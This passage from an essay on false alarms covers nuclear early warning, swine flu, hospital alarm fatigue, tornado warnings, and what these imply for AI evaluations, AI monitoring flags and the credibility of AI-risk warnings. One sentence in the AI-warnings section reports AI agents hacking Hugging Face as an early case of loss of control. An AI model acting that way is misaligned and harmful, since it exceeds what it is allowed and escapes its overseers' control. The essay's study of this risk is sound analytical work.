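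A missed attack would have been catastrophic in each case, but launching missiles over a false alarm would have been about as bad. Since the base rate of attacks was also very low, the threshold for launching should have been extremely high. The threshold for checking the radars, or even starting the bombers' engines, could be far lower. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that the American system had produced 147 false alarms in 18 months serious enough for officers to assess as possible attacks. The system was tolerable only because people could start with steps that did little harm if the alarm was false, and look for independent evidence before going further. Running more tests after an AI warning is like starting the engines, so it requires much less evidence than threatening another country's data centres, which is closer to a launch.

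In the American swine flu campaign of 1976, the government committed itself to an expensive response too early. In February, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a virus that experts thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The expected pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the campaign because of reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies attributed about one extra case to every 100,000 vaccinations, which implies at least 400 cases.

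That doesn't prove that the alarm was unreasonable. If there was a 2 percent chance of a pandemic in which the vaccine would have saved 50,000 lives, the campaign would have saved 1,000 lives on average, far more than the vaccine's side effects took. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding at the same time to make the vaccine and to give it to people. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it, and waited for signs that the virus was spreading. Officials worried that flu would spread too fast for this to work. But by October, when vaccinations began, months had passed without any sign of an epidemic, and nobody had planned a point at which to reconsider.

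These cases don't show that regulators often overreact. In the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of acting on a false alarm about health or the environment. They judged that only four were real false alarms: swine flu, the artificial sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. In many of the remaining cases, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question, and in some the authorities had never regulated.

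The review is good evidence that people call regulations false alarms too readily. It can't show what share of regulations were false alarms, because Hansen and Tickner started with a list of alleged false alarms rather than a sample of regulations. Their count of four false alarms is also a minimum, since some of the unsettled cases may prove to be false alarms. Others may never be settled if the regulation removed the exposure that scientists would need to study.

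### Who pays for each error

All these calculations add up the harm to everyone. A company deciding whether to release a model has reason to count mainly the harm to itself. If it does, and it bears a smaller share of the harm from a miss than of the harm from a false alarm, it will set its threshold higher than is best for society.

Suppose a miss costs society 100 units and a false alarm costs 1. The company would bear 5 percent of the cost of a miss, or 5 units, and half the cost of a false alarm, or 0.5. Its cost ratio is therefore 10, while society's is 100. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, using the company's ratio instead of society's raises the threshold from −0.36 to 1.18.

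| Who chooses the threshold | Dangerous models missed, out of 50 | False alarms | Total harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone counting all the costs | 1.6 | 608 | about 770 |
| The company counting its own | 18.7 | 113 | about 1,980 |

The company reads the test correctly here and may be entirely honest about the results. It still does more harm than a rule that treated every model as dangerous, which would do society 950 units of harm.

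A figure as low as 5 percent is plausible for a large catastrophe because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Bove reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If one of its models helped start a pandemic that did $20 trillion of harm, losing the whole company would cost its owners only about a twentieth of that amount, and the fraction would be smaller for a worse catastrophe.

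Competition has the same effect. When a company withholds a safe model and its customers move to a rival, the company loses the sales, but society loses only the difference in value between the two products. A false alarm can therefore hurt the company more than it hurts society as a whole. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow frontier AI development only as part of an industry-wide move.

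Some pressures work the other way. The company's managers and staff would also suffer in a global catastrophe, and a smaller scandal could bring lawsuits or strict regulation. Anthropic's directors also have a duty to consider the public benefit, which may conflict with shareholders' financial interests, according to the prospectus.

The bias can reverse for filters that affect a small group of users. If a filter delays a new medicine, the patients who would have taken it suffer nearly all the harm, while the company loses a few subscriptions. One widely reported misuse of the model could hurt the company much more. The company may therefore block more biology requests than society would want, even while it releases new models too soon by the same standard.

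## Do people stop responding after false alarms?

A false alarm can also do harm later by making people slower to respond to the next alarm. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response among people who hear many alarms, and the cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust in a source because its earlier warnings proved false. One can occur without the other. A nurse may tire of alarms that are all accurate, and the public may lose trust in a mayor after one needless evacuation. There is fairly good evidence that people respond more slowly where alarms sound all day and few need action. For rarer warnings, such as those for tornadoes, the evidence is mixed.

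### How many hospital alarms matter

Monitors in intensive care track a patient's heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and raise an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. A patient brushing their teeth can trigger a false heart-rhythm alarm. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced about 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8 percent of them false.

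Published figures vary partly because an alarm can be useless in two ways. The monitor may have misread the patient, or the reading may be right but need no response. In the San Francisco data, 168 of the 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm, were accurate, but 93 percent of those 168 episodes ended too soon to need treatment. Paine, Goel and colleagues report in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* that 0.3 percent of all the ventricular tachycardia alarms needed action. So about 96 percent of these alarms were false, and 99.7 percent needed no action.

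The share of alarms that needed action also varied by setting. Across the 24 observational studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed, it ranged from under 1 to 26 percent in adult intensive care, from 20 to 36 percent on adult wards, and from 3 to 13 percent in children's intensive care. It was 1 percent on the only children's ward for which a study gave a figure. Some studies counted only low-oxygen alarms, while others counted nearly all alarms. Often a single person decided whether an alarm had needed action, and nobody checked that judgment.

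### What nurses do

Very few studies have measured whether these alarms change behaviour. Paine and colleagues found only two that compared nurses' response times with how many alarms they had heard.

In the more detailed study, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. When a potentially critical alarm sounded in a room with no staff in it, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They also counted how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

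| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses' quick and slow responses both took longer as needless alarms accumulated. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but slow responses became much slower.

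This pattern fits alarm fatigue, but it has other possible explanations. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill their patients were, and a nurse looking after several difficult patients may have more alarms and less time for each. The count also covered alarms from one patient, and a nurse who has checked the same wriggling baby five times has good reason to think the sixth alarm is more wriggling. That nurse has learned how often that patient's alarms are false, and may be no more tired than before.

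In the other study, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues timed nurses' responses to low-oxygen alarms among adults recovering from surgery. Paine and colleagues report that nurses took 57.6 seconds to reach the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to reach the quarter with the fewest. But response times were not linked to the number of false alarms. If that is right, the nurses slowed down because there were more alarms, not because they trusted them less.

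Bonafide later led a larger study at the same hospital. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, it covered 38 nurses and 100 patients over 551 hours, and the researchers analyzed several influences on response time together. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to respond to others. They also took 15 percent longer to respond with each hour of their shift. HealthDay reports that about 0.5 percent of more than 11,000 alarms needed action, and that slow responses endangered none of the 100 patients. Nurses took twice as long when a patient's family was in the room, perhaps because they expected a parent to call for help.

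Much of the delay therefore looks like sensible triage. The nurses delayed responding to most alarms because most could wait, and they hurried to the kind that couldn't. The researchers suggested that years of needless alarms may affect response times more than those in the previous two hours, which makes the pattern in the table harder to interpret. A hundred patients are also too few to show how often triage leads to a death.

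### Felt fatigue and recorded deaths

Most studies of alarm fatigue measure it by asking nurses how they feel. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that questionnaires were the most common measure, while only six studies observed behaviour or measured alarms directly.

People who are tired of alarms may still respond well to them. In *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses*, Seok, Cho and colleagues (2023) surveyed 90 intensive care nurses in Seoul. Their average fatigue score was high (28.6 out of 44), yet they said they responded to alarms immediately. Seok and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses may have given the answer they thought was correct. Other surveys suggest that fatigue does worsen responses. In one that Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Impact of Frequent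 Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93 percent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. Neither survey measured how quickly nurses responded.

Counts of deaths are more worrying but hard to interpret. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) cite 98 alarm-related injuries, 80 of them fatal, that American hospitals reported to their accrediting body between January 2009 and June 2012. They add that the true number may be up to ten times higher. But "alarm-related" covers broken equipment and badly chosen settings as well as alarm fatigue. Bråberg and colleagues describe one patient who died after staff turned the alarms off following surgery and nobody turned them back on. Staff may have turned them off because false alarms annoyed them, but the patient died because no alarm sounded,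 not because staff ignored one. Nobody can use these counts to calculate how much fatigue reduces hospitals' response to alarms without also knowing how many patients staff saved by answering promptly.

### Quieter wards and safer patients

If false alarms make nurses less responsive, removing those alarms should help patients. Hospitals have found many ways to remove alarms, but few studies show that patients benefited.

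The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the decision threshold, so that the alarm sounds only at a more extreme reading. Paine and colleagues describe a randomised trial in a recovery room where the oxygen alarm sounded at 85 percent saturation instead of the usual 90. Alarms fell by 61 percent, but 6 percent of patients had a real oxygen shortage lasting more than a minute, compared with 2 percent under the usual limit. Any gain in the staff's attention was too small to make up for the later warnings.

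Another hospital in the same review had better results after it began monitoring the oxygen levels of every patient on a ward. It set wide limits and a delay before each alarm, which kept alarms to four per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges. Because the hospital introduced the monitoring and the alarm limits together, the improvement can't be attributed to having few alarms.

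The best recent trial tested alarms that sound when a frail patient gets out of a bed or chair. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, randomised 18 wards in Melbourne to cut back on these alarms or stop using them. Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians decided by majority vote that the alarms would have to prevent 2 falls per 1,000 occupied bed days to be worth the staff time and lost sleep.

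Cutting back narrowly passed this test. The best estimate was 0.22 extra falls per 1,000 bed days, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 2.00 with 95 percent confidence. For wards that stopped using alarms entirely, the best estimate was 0.90 extra falls, but the increase could have been as high as 3.68, so the trial did not settle whether stopping passes the test. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often. The results suggest that many of the alarms were doing little good. They give no sign that fewer alarms made staff better at preventing falls.

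Studies often measure responses to all alarms when they should measure responses to the alarms that need action. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018), 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after mannequins in a simulated ward. Half faced 18 alarms. The other half faced 11, because the researchers had removed seven that needed no action. The first group dealt with 69 percent of its alarms and the second with 87 percent. But 69 percent of 18 is about 12 alarms, while 87 percent of 11 is between 9 and 10, so the first group dealt with more alarms. Both groups had the same eight alarms that needed action. The published percentages don't show whether the first group answered all eight and ignored only alarms that needed no action.

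Some hospitals have reported faster responses to real emergencies after reducing alarms. In a study at Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, response times fell by between 15 and 59 percent after nurses' phones received fewer alarms. But *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 recent publications and found no consistent evidence that quieter units are safer for patients.

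Even a prompt response to an alarm may help less than expected, and where responding does little for the patient, responding more slowly does little harm. ReachMD's *Continuous Postoperative Monitoring Reduces Hypoxemia, Not Other Thresholds* (2026) describes a trial in which staff could see some surgical patients' readings continuously and checked other patients every four hours. Continuous monitoring shortened the time patients spent with low oxygen, but short-term clinical events were broadly similar in the two groups.

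### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

Laboratory experiments can separate causes that occur together in hospitals. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent. For example, a driver complies by braking at a collision warning, and relies on the warning system by glancing at a map because no warning has sounded.

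False alarms can reduce both compliance with an alarm when it sounds and reliance on it when it is silent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), 32 students did a tracking task while watching a simulated system for faults, which an automatic alarm helped them to spot. When the alarm tended to miss faults, the students relied on it less but still complied when it sounded. When it tended to give false alarms, they complied less and also relied on it less, and their overall performance suffered more than with the alarm that missed faults. A designer who lowers an alarm's threshold to reduce misses may therefore lose compliance without gaining reliance.

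Losing trust in the alarm weakens one of the main arguments for a low threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, much of the benefit of a very low threshold came from reassuring people that models that didn't set off the alarm were safe. People who have stopped trusting the alarm may not accept that reassurance, even when the lack of an alarm is strong evidence that a model is safe, and may go back to checking everything themselves or guessing.

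Other experiments varied how many of the alarms were true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people a demanding task that alarms kept interrupting. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so if a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter of them. The rest tended to answer either nearly all or nearly none. In a similar 1995 experiment, Getty, Swets and colleagues found that people also responded more slowly when fewer of the warnings were true.

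Matching, or answering the same share of alarms as are true, is usually a poor policy, though it feels like a reasonable compromise. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true, nobody can tell which, and ignoring a true alarm is 9 times as bad as answering a false one, as it was for the shepherd's villagers. If answering a false alarm does one unit of harm, someone who answers all of 100 alarms does 75 units. Someone who answers a random quarter of them responds to about 19 false alarms but ignores about 19 true ones, for a total of about 188 units. When alarms are indistinguishable, the best policy is to answer all of them if the share that are true is above the break-even probability, and none if it is below.

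People do better than this when they can tell alarms apart. Nurses, for example, ran to the lethal-rhythm alarms and let others wait. Participants in these experiments had little besides the alarm to go on, so the results probably exaggerate how many true alarms an experienced professional would ignore.

### Air traffic controllers

Controllers who direct aircraft between airports get automatic alerts when two planes seem on course to pass too close to each other. Investigators have partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some collisions. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, looked for the effect in recordings of 495 real alerts, of which 45 percent were false. The share of false alerts ranged from 28 to 58 percent across control centres, so they could compare controllers who had experienced different numbers of them.

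Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the extra unanswered alerts did not appear to be true ones, and these controllers were no slower to respond. They had often told a pilot to change course before the alert sounded.

Unlike the students in Dixon's experiment, controllers have a good independent source of evidence. They can see both aircraft on a screen, they have long practice in judging whether paths will cross, and looking takes only a few seconds. When an alert is false, they check the screen and take no further action. The study compared centres rather than randomly assigning controllers to different alerts, so some other feature of the centres with more false alerts may have hidden an effect. It is still good evidence that experts need not ignore true alarms when around half of all alarms are false.

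### Tornado warnings

Members of the public have less expertise than people who respond to alarms at work, and they usually get fewer warnings. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so they are a useful test of whether the cry-wolf effect extends beyond the workplace.

The strongest evidence that people respond less after false alarms comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which examined American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for other influences on casualties, Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. The effect held when they measured the share over different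 areas and periods.

These are large effects on the outcome that matters most. But Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people in areas with many false alarms were less likely to take shelter. They did not observe how people responded to warnings. Those areas may also differ in ways that a statistical model adjusts for imperfectly, such as how hard their storms are to forecast or how well people can see a tornado coming.

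Surveys of whether people act on warnings have produced conflicting results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with a higher share of false warnings were less likely to have taken protective action. Yet a county's actual share did not predict what its residents believed it to be. People also had very different ideas of what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado touches down ten miles away, the forecaster counts the warning as correct, but a family that spent an hour in the cellar may consider it a false alarm.

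*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such drop in protective action. The researchers ran four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they would protect themselves. People generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

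That last result is hard to explain as a response to false alarms, and may only mean that people who pay attention to tornadoes notice more of everything. What people say in a survey can also differ from what they do when a siren sounds at night. So the surveys don't refute the casualty study, but they undermine the simplest explanation of its result, which is that residents count false warnings and trust the forecaster less as the count rises.

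Hurricanes are a more direct comparison because the same people may get two evacuation orders within months. In 1996 South Carolina ordered coastal residents to evacuate before Hurricane Bertha and again before Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) found that the first false alarm had little influence on how residents responded to the second order. However, residents got only two orders, far fewer than the number of alarms a nurse hears in an hour, and they could follow each storm's path themselves.

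Misses can damage trust as well. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed people in a tornado-prone region and found that those who thought their warning system was inaccurate, whether because of false alarms or missed tornadoes, trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a warning. A forecaster who raises the warning threshold to protect public trust may therefore lose it when a tornado strikes without warning. Simmons and Sutter concluded that giving up some detection to avoid false alarms, or the reverse, would have made little difference to the number of casualties.

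### Giving the probability

A yes-or-no warning doesn't show how likely the danger is. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether this contributes to people ignoring warnings after false alarms. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads. If they did not salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. They received a temperature forecast and computer-generated advice on whether to salt, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm.

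People who got more false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made worse decisions, so there was a cry-wolf effect. But slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing had a clearer benefit, because they followed the advice more often and made better decisions. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), a related experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc, also found that inaccurate forecasts reduced trust less when people had been given probabilities.

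Stating a probability helps partly because it changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose a resident thinks it equally likely that 10 percent or only 1 percent of a forecaster's warnings come true. After five warnings with no disaster, the resident should still give the higher rate a 38 percent chance, and after 20 a 13 percent chance. If the forecaster had instead claimed to be 90 percent sure, and the alternative were still 1 percent, a single false alarm would cut the resident's confidence in that claim from 50 to 9 percent. So someone who presents a 10 percent danger as near certain loses trust they would have kept by giving the honest figure.

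Giving a probability also lets people apply their own break-even probabilities. A town with a steep road past a school should salt at a lower chance of ice than a town with flat, empty lanes, but a forecast of only "salt" or "don't salt" gives both the same advice.

These experiments involved small sums of money, a quick result each morning, and dozens of chances to learn, so they are less informative about a danger that someone may face once in a lifetime. They also used probabilities that forecasters could calculate from long experience, which nobody can do for a new kind of danger.

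### What makes people stop responding

The clearest signs of fatigue come from units where a nurse hears many alarms every hour. In Philadelphia, delays were longest when the number of alarms over two hours exceeded 80. There is no good evidence that a few false alarms a year have a similar effect, although one dramatic failure may damage a source's reputation.

Information about each alarm seems to help people use it well. On the Philadelphia wards in the first study, an alarm sent a text message to the nurse's phone with only a room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse couldn't tell from the message whether the problem was a loose wire or a failing heart. The fast responses to lethal-rhythm alarms in the later study suggest that nurses act when an alarm means something specific. Training in how to interpret and adjust alarms may help too, but less. In *Effectiveness of application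 of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that nurses dealt with effectively rose from 38.9 to only 46.9 percent after they got a manual. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, report that new settings and a training session did not resolve alarm fatigue in an intensive care unit. There is even less evidence on whether explaining a false alarm afterwards helps.

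Few studies have varied the effort of responding while keeping everything else the same. The available comparisons suggest that people keep checking when a check is easy. Controllers only have to look at a screen, while a nurse with several patients has to leave one of them to answer an alarm. In the larger Philadelphia study, nurses with a single patient responded faster.

Learning whether an alarm was true or false can make people respond more or less to later ones. In laboratory experiments, people learn within seconds that an alarm was false, and they soon respond less. A true alarm should have the opposite effect, and Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that Philadelphia nurses responded faster if they had already dealt with an alarm that needed intervention. HealthExec's account of the same study seems to contradict this, giving response times of 10.7 minutes after a previous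 alarm and 5.5 minutes without one. Both accounts can be right only if HealthExec counted all previous alarms, including those that needed no intervention.

### How far this applies to AI

A company's capability evaluations are very different from alarms on a hospital ward. A developer tests a few major models a year, specialists spend weeks on the results, and a committee discusses them before the company decides what to do. People are unlikely to become desensitised to warnings that come as long reports. Like air traffic controllers, the specialists can examine the evidence themselves, so past false alarms need not stop them from recognising a true one.

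A group is also less vulnerable to desensitisation than an individual. In *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations*, McLoone, McNamara and Jennings (2023) simulated emergencies on children's wards and found that backup notifications, teamwork and direct observation of patients helped make up for desensitised staff. An AI company has a similar backup if more than one team reads the results or if it lets outside reviewers see them.

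The hospital evidence applies much better to software that screens users' requests or monitors what AI agents do. If such a system sends human reviewers thousands of flags a day, the reviewers are in much the same position as the nurses. A low threshold for flagging could then lead them to skim or dismiss true alarms, particularly if every flag looks alike. Ranking the flags by seriousness and showing what caused each one should help, if reviewers behave as nurses do.

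Committees may still show a slower cry-wolf effect. After several costly false alarms, they might demand stronger evidence, weaken the safeguards that an alarm requires, or redefine the threshold. Some of this would be legitimate learning about the test's predictive value. None of the studies above examined a committee that makes one or two such decisions a year, so it is unknown whether this effect exists or how large it is.

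AI warnings also produce much less feedback than the warnings in all these cases. A nurse finds out within minutes whether a patient is in trouble, and a town knows by morning whether a tornado came. But years without an attack don't show whether an alarm about an AI model was false, so decision-makers can't learn from experience how reliable the alarm is, the way laboratory participants do. They may lose trust in warnings that were correct, or keep trusting a test that is nearly always wrong.

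How the public responds to a warning may depend more on what it believes about earlier warnings than on their actual record. Tornado surveys found a weak connection between belief and record, even though tornadoes leave visible wreckage. The connection is likely to be weaker for AI, where people dispute both what was predicted and whether it happened. An expert who states a probability and a date gives critics a definite claim to check later, and loses less trust if a 10 percent danger does not occur.

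The fear that people will stop paying attention does not by itself justify a higher threshold for AI alarms. In the recovery-room trial, stricter alarm limits removed most of the alarms but tripled the share of patients with a prolonged shortage of oxygen. Whether a higher threshold is worthwhile depends on how much each extra false alarm reduces people's response to later ones, and nobody has measured that for AI evaluations.

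## Have warnings about AI lost credibility?

Most of the best-known warnings about AI gave neither a probability nor a date, so few of them can have been proved wrong. That weakens the critics' claim that people in the AI industry have predicted disaster so often that nobody should believe them any more. But the same vagueness means that the people who gave the warnings have earned little trust by being right.

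### The accusation

Jones (2026) argues in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, that technology leaders have announced one alarming risk after another for years and that none has come to pass. He still thinks rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he says constant exaggeration makes people doubt these dangers too. In 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose similarly described people discounting the predictions because new systems kept coming out and the world didn't end.

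Serazio (2026) points out in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the alarm has changed little since March 2023, although investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into the technology. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that their jobs make them less reliable commentators.

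Some of the failed predictions that Jones lists are promises. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk said about fifteen years ago that a person would walk on Mars within ten years. These are fair evidence that technologists expect things too soon, which is a reason to doubt any warning with a short deadline, but not that they exaggerate danger.

### What the warnings claimed

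When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It gave no probability for these abuses, and called its decision an experiment that it would discuss again in six months. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The alarm about GPT-2 itself was probably false, and it delayed researchers' access to the full model by nine months. But OpenAI had never predicted a catastrophe, and people have since used stronger models for several of the abuses it listed.

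Later warnings were about much greater dangers. In March 2023, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful systems. That May, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. On September 9, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Jones, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within roughly the next ten years at 10 percent.

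| Warning | Probability given | Date given for the danger | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | None | None | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | None | None | No pause and no catastrophe |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | None | Nothing to check |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | "A real risk" | None | Nothing to check |
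| Coxon, September 2026 | "Could" | End of the decade | Not yet due |
| Hubinger, 2026 | 10% | About ten years | Not yet due |

Jones writes that technology leaders called unimaginable risks "imminent" and links to a news report about the extinction statement, but the statement contains no date. Jones also lists loss of control among the fears that never came true. But Farrell (2026), in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*, reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, earlier this year. The hack was far from a catastrophe, but it was an early, small case of the loss of control people had warned about.

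Some proposals for regulation give the critics a better example. In 2023, the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed outside audits and strict security rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ arithmetic operations. It also wanted developers to pause or withdraw any such model that they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already published the weights of a model above that threshold, and this apparently caused no disaster.

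A call for regulation isn't a prediction, as defenders of the warnings point out, but anyone who asks for an expensive response implies that the danger is likely enough to justify it. A critic can therefore argue that the threshold for warning was too low without citing a failed forecast.

### Ninety-nine false alarms

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, thinks the critics are using the wrong standard. Grace argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a needless warning, stopping one attack is worth up to 99 false alarms. This is the shepherd's break-even rule with a threshold of 1 percent. People also now say that someone "cried wolf" when an honest worry comes to nothing, although the boy in the fable was lying.

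People have asked Grace whether AI safety researchers raised false alarms about early GPT models. Grace thinks that answering "no" concedes too much, because it accepts that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful. People who believe they get only one chance to warn of a danger will wait until it is unmistakable.

This arithmetic justifies a long run of false alarms only if about one warning in a hundred is true, and the run itself is some evidence about that rate. If each warning independently has a 1 percent chance of being true, 99 in a row will all be false about 37 percent of the time, so a run that long is only weak evidence against that rate. The chance falls to about 5 percent for 300 in a row, and listeners should then begin to suspect that the warner's estimates are too high. Grace proposes collecting many predictions from each person or movement and scoring them, instead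 of denouncing every danger that fails to appear.

### When the danger is growing

Scott Alexander, in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, explains why early false alarms may be weak evidence against later warnings. In his example, a patient takes 100 milligrams of an experimental drug against a doctor's advice and comes to no harm. The doctor warns against going higher, but 250 and then 500 milligrams also prove safe. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had warned only that the next dose might be fatal, and never claimed to know which dose would be. Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake when they dismiss worries about the next AI model because smaller ones proved safe.

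Alexander also calculates how little a few safe steps should reduce trust in a modest warning. He imagines someone who initially thinks it equally likely that every step in a series has a 2 percent chance of causing disaster or that none has any chance. After three safe steps, that person should still give the 2 percent theory a 48.5 percent chance.

When the danger is growing, listeners can lose some trust in the people giving warnings and still have more reason to act on the next one. Suppose that on one theory the first generation of AI models has a 1 percent chance of causing disaster and the chance doubles with each generation, while on another AI is never dangerous. Someone who finds the two theories equally plausible should put the risk from the first generation at 0.5 percent. After five generations without a disaster, they should consider the alarming theory only 42 percent likely.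 But on that theory the sixth generation has a 32 percent chance of causing disaster, so they should now put the risk at about 13 percent, or 27 times the original figure.

Alexander says this doesn't excuse every repeated warning. A pundit who announces before each election that the Republicans will end democracy should lose credibility when they don't, because nothing makes that outcome more likely with each election. AI models are becoming more capable, but the risk also depends on safeguards. The drug example leaves out the possibility that doctors find an antidote as the dose goes up. Someone who thinks safeguards are keeping pace can accept Alexander's argument and still expect the next model to be no more dangerous than the last.

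### Listeners with less to lose

A warner and a listener can also agree on how likely a danger is but disagree about whether to act. Suppose the shepherd loses 1 unit by shouting and the neighbours lose 1 unit by answering. If a wolf comes and nobody answers, the shepherd loses 100 units, but the neighbours lose only 10 because they own few of the sheep. The shepherd should then shout when the chance of a wolf is above 1 percent, while the neighbours should get up only when it is above 10 percent. At 5 percent, the shepherd is right to shout even though the neighbours are right to stay in bed.

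Shouting the same word every time makes this worse. Suppose the shepherd shouts on 20 nights when the chance of a wolf is 5 percent and on 2 nights when it is 50 percent. On average, 2 of the 22 alarms are true, or 9 percent, so the neighbours ignore them all. If the shepherd also called out the odds, the neighbours would come on the two nights when the risk was high enough to matter to them.

Governments are in a similar position to the neighbours. A government that halts its own AI industry gives up income and perhaps a lead over its rivals, while the whole world shares the benefit of the lower risk. It may therefore believe a warning and still do nothing, so inaction is poor evidence that warnings have lost credibility.

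### Warnings nobody can score

The Center for AI Safety left numbers out of the extinction statement because it wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. People with very different estimates can all sign a statement that doesn't include one. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticised the March letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He then signed the 22-word May statement, which was hardly more nuanced.

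The drawback is that readers have to guess how likely the signatories thought disaster was, and how soon. Readers who thought the signatories expected it within a year or two will feel that the warning was wrong, while those who thought they meant a small chance of disaster some day will see nothing to correct.

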